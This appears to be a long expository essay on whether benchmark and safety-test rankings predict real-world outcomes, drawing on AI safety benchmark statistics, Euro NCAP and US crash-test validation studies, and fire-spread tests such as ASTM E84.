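Porada, Olteanu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* that ranking models "is still a form of measurement". A ranking therefore has to be validated, as a score does, by defining the property being ranked and showing that the test captures it.

Porada and colleagues give an example from coreference resolution, the task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same thing. Two programs, LinkAppend and LingMess, had learned from the same texts. LinkAppend did better on four of five unfamiliar test sets, but LingMess led on the fifth, LitBank, by 65.5 to 64.3. They suggest this is because LitBank's annotators marked only certain kinds of expression, which favoured a program that tends to mark fewer expressions. If so, LingMess won because of how LitBank defines the task, not because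 it was better at the task in general.

Safety tests can have the same problem. A chatbot that refuses readily will do well on a benchmark that counts any engagement with a dangerous topic as a violation. It may do worse on one that also penalises failing to tell a user which household chemicals not to mix. The two benchmarks could therefore rank the same chatbots differently, and each ranking would be correct under its own definition of safety. A ranking is therefore unclear unless its definition of safety is clear.

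### How the mix of difficulty affects the order

Two tests with the same definition can still give different results if one has more hard questions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, worked out how large this effect can be. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. A benchmark score is an average of the model's performance at each level of difficulty, weighted by the share of questions at that level. The cases a tester cares about, which they call the target, may have a different mix of difficulties.

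Two quantities limit the resulting distortion. W (the 1-Wasserstein distance) is the average distance the benchmark's questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target mix. L is a limit on how quickly the gap between the two models can change as difficulty rises. Sun and colleagues prove that the gap on the benchmark and the gap on the target can differ by at most L × W, so a model that leads by more than L × W on the benchmark also leads on the target.

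Suppose L is 0.5, so the gap could change by at most 50 percentage points from the easiest questions to the hardest, and W is 0.16. Then L × W is 8 percentage points, so a lead of 10 points would hold, but a lead of 5 points might reverse.

The theorem is also consistent with the example of 10 severe uses per million. If severe uses are at 1 on the scale and routine uses are at 0, L has to be at least 10.01 points, because A leads by 10 percentage points at the severe end and trails by 0.01 at the routine end. W is almost 1, because the test has only severe cases and real use has hardly any. The possible distortion is therefore just over 10 points, slightly more than A's lead, so the theorem does not rule out the reversal.

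Sun and colleagues measured W for 25 popular benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, coding and medicine, all of which test capability rather than safety. W was at least 0.10 for ten of them and was highest, at 0.178, for the science benchmark ScienceQA. Their target was an even spread of difficulty, which they defend as a neutral choice when nobody knows the right mix. The results therefore show that many of the benchmarks over-represent certain levels of difficulty, but not how far any of them is from real use or how often an order reverses.

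The theorem is also hard to apply to severe tests because, to find L, testers have to know how the gap between two models changes between severe and routine cases. Testers who have run only severe cases have no data on this.

If every model's chance of success depended only on its general ability and the difficulty of the question, the abler model would be ahead at every level of difficulty, and changing the mix of easy and hard questions could not reverse the order. Real models don't fit this assumption. Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, sorted the questions of two language benchmarks, SQuAD and MultiNLI, by difficulty and divided each benchmark into ten test sets, from easiest to hardest. They compared 125 models on SQuAD and 10 on MultiNLI. On both, seven of the ten sets ranked the models significantly differently from the full benchmark, when chance would produce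 about one such set in twenty.

Kovatchev and Lease also compared two of the best SQuAD models, which had the same overall score of 90. One appeared to be better on easy questions and the other on hard ones, so a test made only of hard questions would have separated them. Kovatchev and Lease found that rankings were less sensitive to the choice of questions than scores were, which agrees with the evidence from ImageNet. But rankings can still change with the questions, and difficulty is what the designer of a severe test changes most.

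### What a clean result can show

If a model's true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, its chance of passing every item on a severe test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of a model that passes every item. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). A model that passes all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench could still fail up to 0.57% of such requests, or about one in 174.

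The bound applies only to requests like those in the sample. If 10 uses in a million resemble AdvBench, a clean result limits failures on those requests to about 0.06 per million uses, but it sets no limit on failures in the other 999,990. Kaur proves the general point with the extreme case of a model that fails only on inputs that the test almost never includes but that make up nearly all of its real use. The model will probably pass the test even though it fails for nearly every user.

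Testers need an assumption linking a test to real use before they can apply its results there. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

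The trials may not be independent either. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the rest. If AdvBench consisted of groups of 25 related prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, its 520 items would provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound would then be about 2% instead of 0.57%.

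According to Kaur, safety benchmarks can still provide evidence, but how much depends on how rare the failure is. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model fails 1% of requests or only 0.5%. Seeing no failures on 520 independent items is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, seeing no failures is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so the tester learns very little.

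Ranking two models takes more data than setting a limit on one model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails on 1% of requests and one that fails on 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, the chance is about 19%. Two good models may therefore tie or finish in the wrong order, even if one fails half as often on the kind of request the benchmark contains.

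A more severe test can produce stronger evidence from fewer trials, but only if it separates safe models from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An acceptable model is then nine times as likely as an unsafe one to withstand the attack. If the team also breaks 85% of the acceptable models, that ratio falls to 1.5. A scenario that defeats almost every model therefore gives a buyer little reason to prefer the few that survive it.

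## Field data: crash-test ratings checked against road injuries

Before MLCommons, Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, was already publishing safety ratings that were not meant as forecasts. It crashes new cars and awards them stars, with the backing of transport ministries, motoring clubs, insurers and research institutes. *Comparison of Euro NCAP Test Results with Folksam Car Model Safety Ratings*, a 2001 conference paper by Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall, says the scores are meant to show how far a manufacturer has applied best practice, and "not to predict the real-life outcome". The paper still compares the stars with Swedish drivers' injuries, to confirm that cars were improving and to find dangers that the laboratory missed. Researchers have compared crash-test results with road injuries since the 1980s, but AI safety benchmarks mostly lack a similar check of rankings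 from severe, staged events against harm in use.

### Three tests and their grades

The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, has run a frontal crash test for consumers since 1979. A car hits a rigid wall at 35 mph with a belted dummy in each front seat. The crash has 36% more energy than the 30 mph crash NHTSA uses to check whether cars meet the legal minimum. Sensors record the acceleration of the dummies' heads and chests and the load on their thighs. Engineers convert the head's acceleration into a number called the head injury criterion (HIC), and the HIC into a probability of injury. One formula that NHTSA has used converts a HIC of 500 to a 3% chance of a severe head injury and a HIC of 1,000 to a 17% chance. By 1995 NHTSA was combining the head and chest results into one risk of serious injury and using it to rate cars from one to five stars.

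Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997. According to the AA, a British motoring organisation, the early ratings were based on two crashes. In one, 40% of the car's front struck a deformable barrier at 40 mph, and in the other, a trolley hit the driver's door at 30 mph. A car could earn up to 16 points for the frontal crash and 18 for the side impact, and the star bands were divided at 8, 16, 24 and 32 points. European stars therefore corresponded to ranges of points, unlike US stars, which corresponded to ranges of injury risk in one kind of crash.

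Since 2009 the European rating has also covered children, pedestrians and driver-assistance systems. Bäumer, Hautzinger and Pfeiffer warn in *Method Development Study on Generating a Safety Performance Indicator* that results from different years are barely comparable, because Euro NCAP has repeatedly changed the tests, their weights and the scores needed for each star.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, began its own offset test in 1995. The driver's side of the car hits a deformable barrier at 40 mph, and IIHS rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

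### Separating the car from its driver

A simple way to check crash-test ratings is to compare them with the number of deaths per car on the road for each model. Researchers did this in 1983 for the early US tests and found no substantial relationship between test results and death rates, even when they looked only at belted occupants, frontal crashes or cars of similar size. Models that met the legal limit for the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) had 207 driver deaths per million registered cars a year, compared with 217 for models that exceeded it. Among the models that met the limit, the rate ranged from 73 to 341.

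Differences between drivers could easily produce a range that wide. A model's death rate is the number of crashes per car multiplied by the chance that a crash kills the driver, and a crash test concerns only that chance. A fast car popular with young men may protect its driver as well as any other car and still have a high death rate because its owners crash often. A model whose owners drive long distances will also look worse than one that is rarely driven.

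To keep differences in driver behavior from distorting the comparison, Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, a study for NHTSA, examined only head-on collisions between two cars. Both drivers were in the same crash, however recklessly one of them had behaved, so survival depended mainly on how well each car protected its driver, the cars' weights, and the drivers' age and sex. Weight, age and sex have large effects. For head-on collisions between belted 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars and belted 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars, Kahane's formulas predicted 10.8 times as many deaths among the women.

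Kahane found 396 fatal collisions in which both drivers wore belts and both cars closely matched a tested model. In 125 of them, one car's dummy had recorded a chest acceleration above 56 g (56 times the acceleration of gravity) and the other's had not. Eighty drivers died in the cars with the worse reading and 74 in the cars with the better one, which looks like a small difference. But given the weights, ages and sexes involved, the formulas predicted only 68.2 deaths in the worse group and 77.6 in the better one. The reduction in risk is therefore

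1 − (74/80) ÷ (77.6/68.2) = 19%

Dividing the cars by head injury score gave a reduction of 14%, and dividing them by a weighted score for head, chest and thighs gave 26%. These figures probably overstate the test's predictive validity a little. Kahane chose the 56 g boundary because it gave the largest reduction for a sample of about that size, and fitted the weights in the combined score to the same collisions used to evaluate it.

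Judged on thigh loads alone, the better cars had a 20% lower death rate, although leg injuries by themselves rarely kill. Kahane could not fully explain this, but noted that well-designed cars tend to do well on every measurement. If so, the thigh reading predicts survival because it reflects careful design overall. In that case, a manufacturer who improved only the padding around the dummy's knees would get a better score without lowering the death rate.

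The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for the US Congress, was more critical. GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995) sorted the tested models into fifths by their predicted risk of serious injury. The worst fifth had significantly more driver deaths in frontal crashes per registered vehicle. The other four fifths did not differ significantly, although their average predicted risk ranged from 9% to 31%. GAO's death rates still reflected differences in mileage and driving, which may have hidden smaller effects. But Kahane's low-scoring groups, like GAO's, were roughly the worst fifth of cars. Both analyses therefore support avoiding the worst performers, but neither shows that differences in rank among the other cars matter much.

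The ranking was not very reliable either, because NHTSA usually crashed only one car of each model. GAO compared NHTSA's results with the manufacturers' own tests of the same models, which followed essentially the same procedure. Only about half of the models would have received the same number of stars in both tests, and 8% would have moved by two stars or more. A car with four stars on its first test could get two to five on its second. So a four-star car might have outscored a three-star one by chance.

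### The paired comparison

Swedish researchers used a method that works for crashes of every type between two cars, including those in which nobody died. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*, applied it to police reports from 1994 to 2000. They called the car under study the case car and the car it hit the opponent. These are their counts of severe and fatal injuries in crashes involving cars with three Euro NCAP stars:

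| | Opponent's driver injured | Opponent's driver not injured |
|---|---|---|
| Three-star car's driver injured | 68 (x₁) | 59 (x₂) |
| Three-star car's driver not injured | 140 (x₃) | Unknown (x₄) |

Suppose that there were N crashes in all, that a share p of them injured the driver of the three-star car, and that a share q injured the opponent's driver. Then x₁ + x₂ = Np and x₁ + x₃ = Nq. Dividing one by the other gives

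R = (x₁ + x₂)/(x₁ + x₃) = p/q

Because N cancels out, R can be calculated without knowing how many crashes left both drivers unhurt, how many three-star cars were on the road or how far their owners drove. Here R is 127/208, or 0.61, which means drivers of three-star cars suffered 61 severe or fatal injuries for every 100 among the drivers they collided with.

The opponents are a sample of all the cars in traffic, so they serve as a reference system. Ratios for cars with different numbers of stars are therefore comparable, as long as the opponents are similar. But the average car gets safer every year, which creates the same problem as AILuminate's changing reference score. Lie and colleagues estimated this improvement at 1.5% a year and corrected for it. Without this correction, a model whose crashes happened ten years ago would look about 15% better than it should.

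Weight needs a correction too. When two cars collide, conservation of momentum determines how much the speed of each one changes:

Δv₁ = v × M₂/(M₁ + M₂)

Here v is the speed at which the two cars approach each other, and M₁ and M₂ are their masses. If a 1,200 kg car and an 1,800 kg car collide at a combined 100 km/h, the lighter car's speed changes by 60 km/h and the heavier car's by 40 km/h. Extra weight therefore improves a car's R both by making the crash milder for its own driver and by making it harsher for the other driver.

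Lie and Tingvall estimated that each 100 kg changes the risk of injury by 7%. The three-star cars weighed 1,450 kg on average and their opponents 1,297 kg, a difference of 153 kg. Multiplying 0.61 by 1.07 to the power of 1.53 removes the extra harm that the heavier cars did to their opponents, and the result is 0.68. Multiplying by the same factor again removes the protection that the extra weight gave the heavier cars' own drivers, and the result is 0.75. The second step is needed to compare the result with laboratory tests, because hitting a fixed barrier is equivalent to hitting a car of the same weight.

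| Euro NCAP stars | R, severe or fatal injury | R after both weight corrections | R for any injury, after both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Two | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Three | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Four | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.04 |

Lie and Tingvall conclude that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. That is a fair summary for a buyer, who benefits from a car's weight as well as its design. With the effects of weight removed, severe or fatal injuries were 16% less likely with three stars than with two, and 21% less likely with four. The data barely distinguish three stars from four, partly because only 59 of these crashes involved four-star cars.

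More stars brought no clear benefit when injuries of all kinds were counted together. Most of these injuries were minor, but minor injuries include neck injuries that can cause pain for years.

Lie and Tingvall also cautioned that Euro NCAP cannot forecast how any single model will fare in real crashes, and that even the good overall correlation does not prove that the system has predictive value. Manufacturers who take safety seriously tend to do well both in the test and on the road, so the star ratings might only reflect which manufacturers do so. A car designed only to score well could then get a high rating without doing well on the road.

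### Later checks in Europe and the United States

The 2001 paper added a better measure of harm from Folksam, a Swedish insurer that has rated cars from real crashes since the mid-1980s. Folksam multiplies a car model's relative risk of injury by the average chance that an injury in that model kills or permanently disables the person. To estimate the chances of disability, researchers had followed 12,000 injured people for at least five years. Lie and colleagues found that each additional Euro NCAP star was associated with a 12% lower risk of severe or fatal injury in police records, and a 7% lower risk of death or permanent disability on Folksam's measure.

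On Folksam's measure, the whole improvement came from injuries being less severe. After the weight correction, the relative risk of being injured at all was 1.08 for two, three and four stars alike. When Lie and colleagues left out minor neck injuries, which the crash tests of the time did not assess, the chance that an injury killed or disabled someone fell by 26% per star instead of 7%. This is a form of discriminant evidence, because the stars were a better guide to the kinds of injury the tests measured than to a kind they did not. The 26% figure is imprecise because only 27 injured drivers of four-star cars remained in that calculation.

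British data were less encouraging. *An evaluation of the EuroNCAP crash test safety ratings* (2007) compared each body region's score with injuries to that region, using detailed investigations of crashes from 1996 to 2005. After allowing for seat belts, the cars' relative weights and crash severity, it found a significant relationship only for the pelvis, thigh and knee in frontal crashes. Comparing scores by body region is a harder test than comparing groups of cars by star rating, and the result does not rule out an overall effect. But a buyer worried about head injuries had little reason to choose a car by its head score.

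*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) compared IIHS ratings with driver deaths in the United States. When two rated vehicles collided head-on, the odds of dying were 74% lower for the driver of a vehicle rated good than for the driver of one rated poor. Across all types of two-vehicle crashes, the estimated reduction was 34% and was not statistically significant. Driver deaths per registered vehicle were generally lower for good vehicles than for poor ones, but the rates for acceptable and marginal vehicles did not always fall in between. The correlation was therefore strongest in head-on crashes, which most resemble the test.

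Even the result for head-on crashes was imprecise, with a confidence interval of 28% to 91%. IIHS's public announcement, *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004), gave the 74% figure without the interval.

The largest study, the Swedish *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP* by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, analysed 202,360 two-car crashes and the hospital records of 57,863 injured people. Compared with two-star cars, five-star cars had a 22% (±4 percentage points) lower risk of serious or fatal injury, a 40% (±16) lower risk of death and a 42% (±4) lower risk of permanent impairment. An earlier Swedish comparison put the difference in deaths at 68% (±32). The direction of the effect is well established, but its size is less certain for deaths because they are rare even in a very large sample.

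This time the ratings also tracked injuries of every severity, including minor ones. One possible reason is that Euro NCAP added rear-end crash tests in 2009, which addressed the neck injuries that its earlier ratings missed.

Some of the gap between two and five stars probably reflects the cars' age. Newer cars are generally safer, and SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, notes that a growing share of tested models receive high ratings, so five-star cars tend to be newer than two-star cars. For a buyer choosing between two new models, the benefit is probably smaller than 22%.

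### Tuning a car to the test

In their 2001 paper, Lie and colleagues warned that a manufacturer could design a car to perform well in Euro NCAP's tests without considering real crashes. They thought this problem, an example of Goodhart's law, had not been a risk at first but would become one as good results grew more valuable.

The most detailed version of this objection came in 2024 from a researcher who had once supported the US frontal test. The researcher first argued that crashes as severe as the test are rare. The 35 mph test crash changes a car's speed by about 39 mph, including the rebound. In a national sample from 1994 to 2015, only 0.33% of belted occupants in frontal crashes experienced a change of 35 to 40 mph, and they accounted for 8.6% of the severe injuries. About half of the severe injuries happened at changes of up to 26 mph, because many more people are in those crashes,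 even though the risk to each person is far lower (0.16% at 15 to 20 mph, against 7.3% at 35 to 40 mph).

The next step in the objection is that a car that does better at 35 mph may do worse at 20. Engineers can stiffen the front of a car to keep a violent crash from pushing the engine and steering wheel into the driver. In a slower crash, where nothing would have reached the driver anyway, the stiffer car stops more abruptly and the occupants' bodies absorb more force. The injury curves of an old car and a new one can then cross, a possibility that the monotonicity argument for crash tests does not exclude.

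Dummy readings suggest that manufacturers have had little room to improve their test results for some time. For small and midsize cars, the average HIC for the driver fell by 40% from 1980 to 1990 and was 76% below its 1980 level by 2020, but the improvement after 2000 was not statistically significant. Chest acceleration fell by 18% in the first decade and hardly changed after that. On the road, 1.66% of belted drivers in frontal crashes suffered a serious injury in cars from model years 1961 to 1989, compared with 1.39% in cars from 2010 to 2021. The 2024 analysis treats this difference as no meaningful change and concludes that manufacturers have been tuning seat belts and airbags to earn star ratings.

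The analysis compares injury risks in two periods to explain how the test could have improved cars without reducing injuries. In the most violent crashes, severe injuries were about twice as likely in 1988–1991 as in 1994–2015, but in crashes below 30 mph only 0.4 times as likely. Applying the earlier risks to the later crashes gives 9,144 more injuries at high speed and 8,959 fewer at low speed, so the total differs by less than 1%.

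That near-perfect balance depends on the assumption that the factor of 0.4 also applied to crashes below 20 mph, for which the earlier data gave no risks. Those crashes produced 29.4% of the 27,045 severe injuries in the later period, or about 7,950. On that assumption, they account for roughly 4,800 of the 8,959 injuries that offset the gains at high speed. If the risk below 20 mph had not changed, the analysis would have found the later cars about 15% safer overall.

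### Why the American and Swedish findings differ

Kullgren and colleagues found that in Sweden, cars launched from 2015 to 2018 had a 58% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than cars launched from 1980 to 1984, and a 73% lower risk of permanent impairment. *Developments in car crash safety since the 1980s* (2020), which covers Swedish crashes from 2000 to 2019, also reports steady progress.

The American and Swedish results disagree partly because the American data are too imprecise to show whether cars improved. The American figures of 1.66% and 1.39% have standard errors of 0.37 and 0.33 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 75% to a rise of about 40%. A decline as large as the Swedish one fits inside that interval. The American figures also measure a different outcome, the share of occupants in frontal tow-away crashes who were seriously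 injured, whereas the Swedish figures cover two-car crashes of every type and include lasting disability.

The American analysis sorted people by model year, seat and belt use, without adjusting for their age or the speed of the crash. If the people or crashes in the newer cars differed from those in the older ones, the results could hide a real improvement or show a false one. The paired comparison avoids much of this problem by comparing cars in the same crash. But it can also overstate progress, because a car's ratio improves if its stiff front injures more people in the other car. Lie and colleagues did not correct for this in 2001, though they cited evidence that stiffness matters less than weight.

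The American objection is about one frontal crash into a wall, whereas Euro NCAP has used several kinds of crash and revised its tests repeatedly. Cars could therefore have become safer in Sweden for reasons unrelated to the US frontal test. The Swedish evidence is stronger on whether newer and better-rated cars protect people, since it has more crashes and a better comparison. The American objection is still a good reason to doubt that further gains on the 35 mph test would prevent many injuries.

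Lie and Tingvall had looked for the predicted harm in milder crashes and found that cars with three or four stars did no worse in them than cars with two stars or none. The higher-rated cars had the same risk of serious or fatal injury as the lower-rated ones at a change in speed about 12% greater. But the method could not cover very mild crashes, and the cars dated from the first years of Euro NCAP, before manufacturers had much time to tune their designs to the tests.

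The evidence of tuning is more direct for driver-assistance systems, such as automatic braking. A Euro NCAP official told Auto Express that small variations in the test scenarios had a tremendous effect on how these systems performed, and that some manufacturers were optimising them for the tests instead of real situations. Euro NCAP has responded by reserving the right to vary the scenarios from 2026, which will make it harder for manufacturers to tune cars to the tests. It also announced that its frontal tests would use computer simulations to help cover a wider range of body types, including older people.

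A rating also becomes less useful for comparison as more cars earn the top score. In one batch of Euro NCAP results, 18 of 23 new cars received five stars. Teoh and Monfort (2023) explain in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* that nearly every vehicle was earning a good rating on IIHS's offset test by 2012, when IIHS introduced a harder test in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier. Drivers of vehicles rated good on the new test were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of vehicles rated poor. For vehicles rated acceptable, the figure was 11%, so the test was again better at identifying the worst vehicles than at ranking the others.

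### What the ratings predict

These studies support the prediction that, in crashes serious enough to injure someone, people in a group of highly rated cars will on average suffer fewer severe injuries than people in a group of poorly rated ones. Euro NCAP did not claim to make this prediction. Researchers in two countries found this pattern using different tests and different records, and it holds after they account for car weight.

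Crash-test ratings do not predict how often a car will crash. Suppose that a five-star car has a 22% lower risk of serious injury in a crash than a two-star car, but that its owners crash 30% more often. Its rate of serious injuries is then 0.78 × 1.3, or about 1.01 times that of the two-star car, so the two rates are almost equal despite the difference in protection. An insurer setting premiums would need to know both the injury risk per crash and the crash frequency, but a parent buying a car for a particular teenager can reasonably use the stars, because the same teenager will drive whichever car the parent buys.

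A result for groups of models does not establish how two particular models rank. Kahane warned that a model with the better score would not necessarily have the lower death rate. The result also may not hold for other kinds of vehicle. In one US comparison, frontal ratings matched the fatality records of passenger cars but not those of trucks.

The effect on total casualties is even harder to establish. Bäumer and colleagues matched Euro NCAP results to the German car fleet from 2014 to 2020 and found that a 1% rise in the fleet's average score was associated with a 0.7% fall in accident costs. But scores rose throughout those years, so anything else that made roads safer then could have contributed to the fall. SWOV also considers Euro NCAP's net effect hard to quantify, though it accepts that people in cars with more stars suffer fewer severe injuries in two-car collisions.

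## Field data: fire tests and bank stress tests

US building officials rely on a fire test whose results, like Euro NCAP's stars, were never meant as forecasts. Its predictive record is worse than that of crash tests. The test's ranking of wood, plasterboard and similar materials has mostly matched their ranking in burning rooms, but it has been dangerously wrong for some plastic foams.

### The tunnel test

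In the test, known as ASTM E84, technicians mount a strip of material 24 feet long and 20 inches wide on the ceiling of a 25-foot tunnel. They light two gas burners at one end and supply a steady draught. The burner flame covers the first 4.5 feet. For ten minutes the technicians watch through windows to see how much further the flame spreads, up to 19.5 feet.

They then plot distance against time, ignoring any retreat of the flame, and measure the area A under the curve in foot-minutes. The flame-spread index is:

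index = 0.515 × A, if A is at most 97.5

index = 4,900 / (195 − A), if A is larger

A flame that spreads steadily along the tunnel and reaches the end after ten minutes gives an area of 97.5 and an index of 50.

The scale is set by two reference materials, cement board and red oak. Flame does not spread along cement board, which scores 0. Technicians adjust the fire so that flame travels the length of a red oak specimen in 5.5 minutes. That time gave an index of exactly 100 under the formula used until 1976, and gives about 91 under the present formula if the flame moves at a constant speed. The index is therefore relative to a reference, as AILuminate's grades are, but red oak, unlike AILuminate's reference, does not improve from year to year.

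Building codes group the results into classes. Class A runs from 0 to 25, Class B from 26 to 75 and Class C from 76 to 200.

ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Surface Burning Characteristics of Building Materials* (2024) describes its results as "only comparative measurements" against two reference materials under the test's fire conditions. It adds that the test "does not by itself incorporate all factors required" to assess hazard or risk in actual fires.

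### The index and burning rooms

Parker (1983), in *An Assessment of Correlations Between Laboratory and Full Scale Experiments*, compared the index with four series of experiments in which researchers lined full-size rooms or corridors with materials and set fire to them. These fires were also staged, so the comparison doesn't extend to deaths or injuries, but burning a lined room is much closer to a real fire than burning a strip in a tunnel.

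The index ranked conventional materials fairly well. Five materials that covered both the walls and the ceiling of a room corner ranked in the same order by index and by peak temperature. The orders also matched in a mobile home corridor when researchers varied the wall material and kept the ceiling the same. When they put eight materials on the walls only, two kinds of plywood were out of order, though Parker judged the broad code classes still adequate for their purpose. In another set of corner tests, which combined various wall materials with an acoustic tile ceiling, there was very little correlation even between classes.

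Two rigid polyisocyanurate foams had indices of 22 and 23, which put them in Class A, while a plywood had an index of 178. Yet rooms lined with the foams reached flashover, the point at which fire engulfs the whole room, much sooner than a room lined with the plywood, so the materials with the lower indices were more dangerous. In another series, two materials with indices of about 30, one of them a polyurethane foam treated with fire retardant, led to flashover in well under a minute.

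Parker also pointed out that materials have no unique order of hazard in a room fire. The order depends partly on whether the researcher records peak temperature, time to flashover or smoke, and partly on how the fire starts. Most combustible materials will produce flashover if the first flame is large enough, so an inspector would want to know whether a burning wastebasket is enough or whether it takes a burning armchair. To find out, a laboratory would have to test each material in a series of increasingly severe room fires. Parker considered this too expensive in most cases, which is why laboratories fix one level of severity and rank the materials at that level.

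The choice of level can decide the result. Dietenberger, Grexa and colleagues exposed wall linings to a 100-kilowatt flame for ten minutes and then raised it to 300 kilowatts. A room with fire-retardant polyurethane foam on the walls and a gypsum ceiling reached flashover after 10.5 minutes, so they would have recorded no flashover if they had stopped at ten minutes.

### How a foam can pass in the tunnel and fail in a room

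The way technicians calculate the index partly explains this. On one polyurethane foam that Parker examined, the flame shot 5.5 feet past the burner flame within seconds and then stopped. The area under the curve was therefore about 5.5 × 10, or 55, and the index about 28. A flame that takes the full ten minutes to reach the end of the tunnel gets a worse index of 50, although it would give people in a building far more time to leave.

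This leaves the question of why the flame stopped. It had not run out of oxygen, because the concentration on the tunnel floor barely fell. It had not run out of foam either, because five minutes of fire did not consume the full two inches of thickness. Parker's hypothesis starts from the observation that the area of a flame grows in proportion to the heat the material releases. Let q be the heat released by each square metre of burning surface, in kilowatts, and f the area of flame that each kilowatt produces, which Parker measured at 0.022 square metres. Each square metre of burning material then adds f × q square metres of flame. If f × q is below 1, each burning patch sets fire to a smaller patch and the spread dies out. If it is above 1, the fire feeds itself. When the spread does die out, the flame's final length is

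x = x₀ / (1 − fq)

where x₀ is the length of the burner flame, 1.37 metres. The foam released roughly 23 kilowatts per square metre, so fq was about 0.5 and the flame should have doubled in length, adding about 1.4 metres. It actually added 1.7.

The flame becomes self-sustaining when q passes 45, so it would never have stopped if the foam had released only about twice as much heat. This is quite possible in a burning room, where the surroundings heat the material more intensely than the tunnel does. Canadian researchers produced a mild version of the effect by laying aluminium foil on the tunnel floor to reflect heat back onto a polyurethane foam. The flame then spread 8 feet instead of 6. Some foams also reach ignition temperature very quickly, so a self-sustaining flame spreads over them fast.

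Parker's figures for heat release were imprecise, and the formula is a simplification. But the hypothesis fits the results, because the plywood performed worse than the foam at the heat level in the tunnel and better than the foam at the heat level in the room.

Canada tried to fix the problem by changing the formula to divide the greatest distance the flame reached by the time it took. This correctly gave the fast-burning foams worse scores, but did not predict how much sooner than plywood they would bring a room to flashover. Of the laboratory tests Parker compared for that series, burning a quarter-size model of the room best predicted the time to flashover, so making the test more like the real situation worked better than rescoring the old one.

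### Other countries' tests

Officials outside the United States used different tests, and these often disagreed with one another. Orphanides (1973), in *Foreign Technology Concerning Fire Safety Aspects of Polymeric Materials*, describes a survey by the fire researcher Howard Emmons. An international group sent samples of the same 24 materials to six European countries, and each country ranked them by combustibility using its own standard test. One country ranked phenolic foam as the most combustible, while another ranked it 23.5, nearly the least combustible. In a Scientific American article (1974), Emmons argued that better fire protection depends on a better understanding of how fire works.

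The survey could not show which country's test was right, or even that any of them was wrong, since one test might measure how easily a material ignites and another how much heat it gives off. To judge the tests, researchers had to burn the same materials in a room.

Östman and Nussbaum (1987) made that comparison in *National Standard Fire Tests in Small Scale* for 13 wall and ceiling materials, using seven tests from five countries. The table shows some of their results.

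| Material | Time to flashover in the room (min:s) | British fire propagation test | German class | Dutch flashover class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid polyurethane foam | 0:14 | Unclassified | B3 | 4 |
| Expanded polystyrene | 2:12 | Unclassified | B1 | 1 |
| Particle board | 2:30 | Unclassified | B2 | 3 |
| Melamine-faced particle board | 7:45 | Class 0 | B2 | 2 |
| Gypsum board with plastic covering | 10:15 | Unclassified | B1 | 2 |
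| Plain gypsum board | None | Class 0 | B1 | 1 |

Class 0, B1 and 1 are the best results in the table. Östman and Nussbaum called the general agreement between the small tests and the room test surprisingly good, apart from large errors for certain materials. The 13 materials make 78 pairs, and the Dutch classes contradict the room test in only eight, all of which include polystyrene. Polystyrene melted in several of the tests, and in the Dutch one it shared the top class with plain gypsum board, which never reached flashover. A complete Dutch classification also required a flame-spread test, which would probably have lowered polystyrene's grade.

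A rank correlation can conceal an error like this. Suppose a test puts 12 of the 13 materials in the right order but ranks the fourth most dangerous as the safest. Spearman's rho is still 0.75, which a researcher might reasonably report as good agreement. But a builder who bought the material ranked safest would have a room that reaches flashover in just over two minutes.

The British test was wrong in a different way. It gave its best result to melamine-faced particle board, which reached flashover before any of the gypsum boards. Two of the covered gypsum boards did not qualify for Class 0, even though they reached flashover only after the researchers tripled the size of the flame.

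### Why the caveat did not govern use

In the 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, challenged the plastics industry over the fire safety of foams. Materials Engineering's *FTC Says Plastics Are a Serious Fire Hazard* (1973) covered the agency's position on materials including polyurethane and polystyrene foams. The industry settled the following year, and Building Official and Code Administrator's *Plastics Industry Makes Peace With FTC* (1974) reported that the consent orders called for a hazard alert to users. The FTC was also considering rules on what sellers had to disclose about flammability and what they could not claim, but it postponed the hearing on them in a January 1975 notice, *Disclosure Requirements and Prohibitions Concerning the Flammability of Plastics* (1975).

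The index nevertheless stayed in the building codes. The 2012 US codes required foam plastics to have an E84 index of no more than 75 (as quoted in IIBEC, 2013). All the fast-burning foams in Parker's comparison with indices between 22 and 30 would have met that limit.

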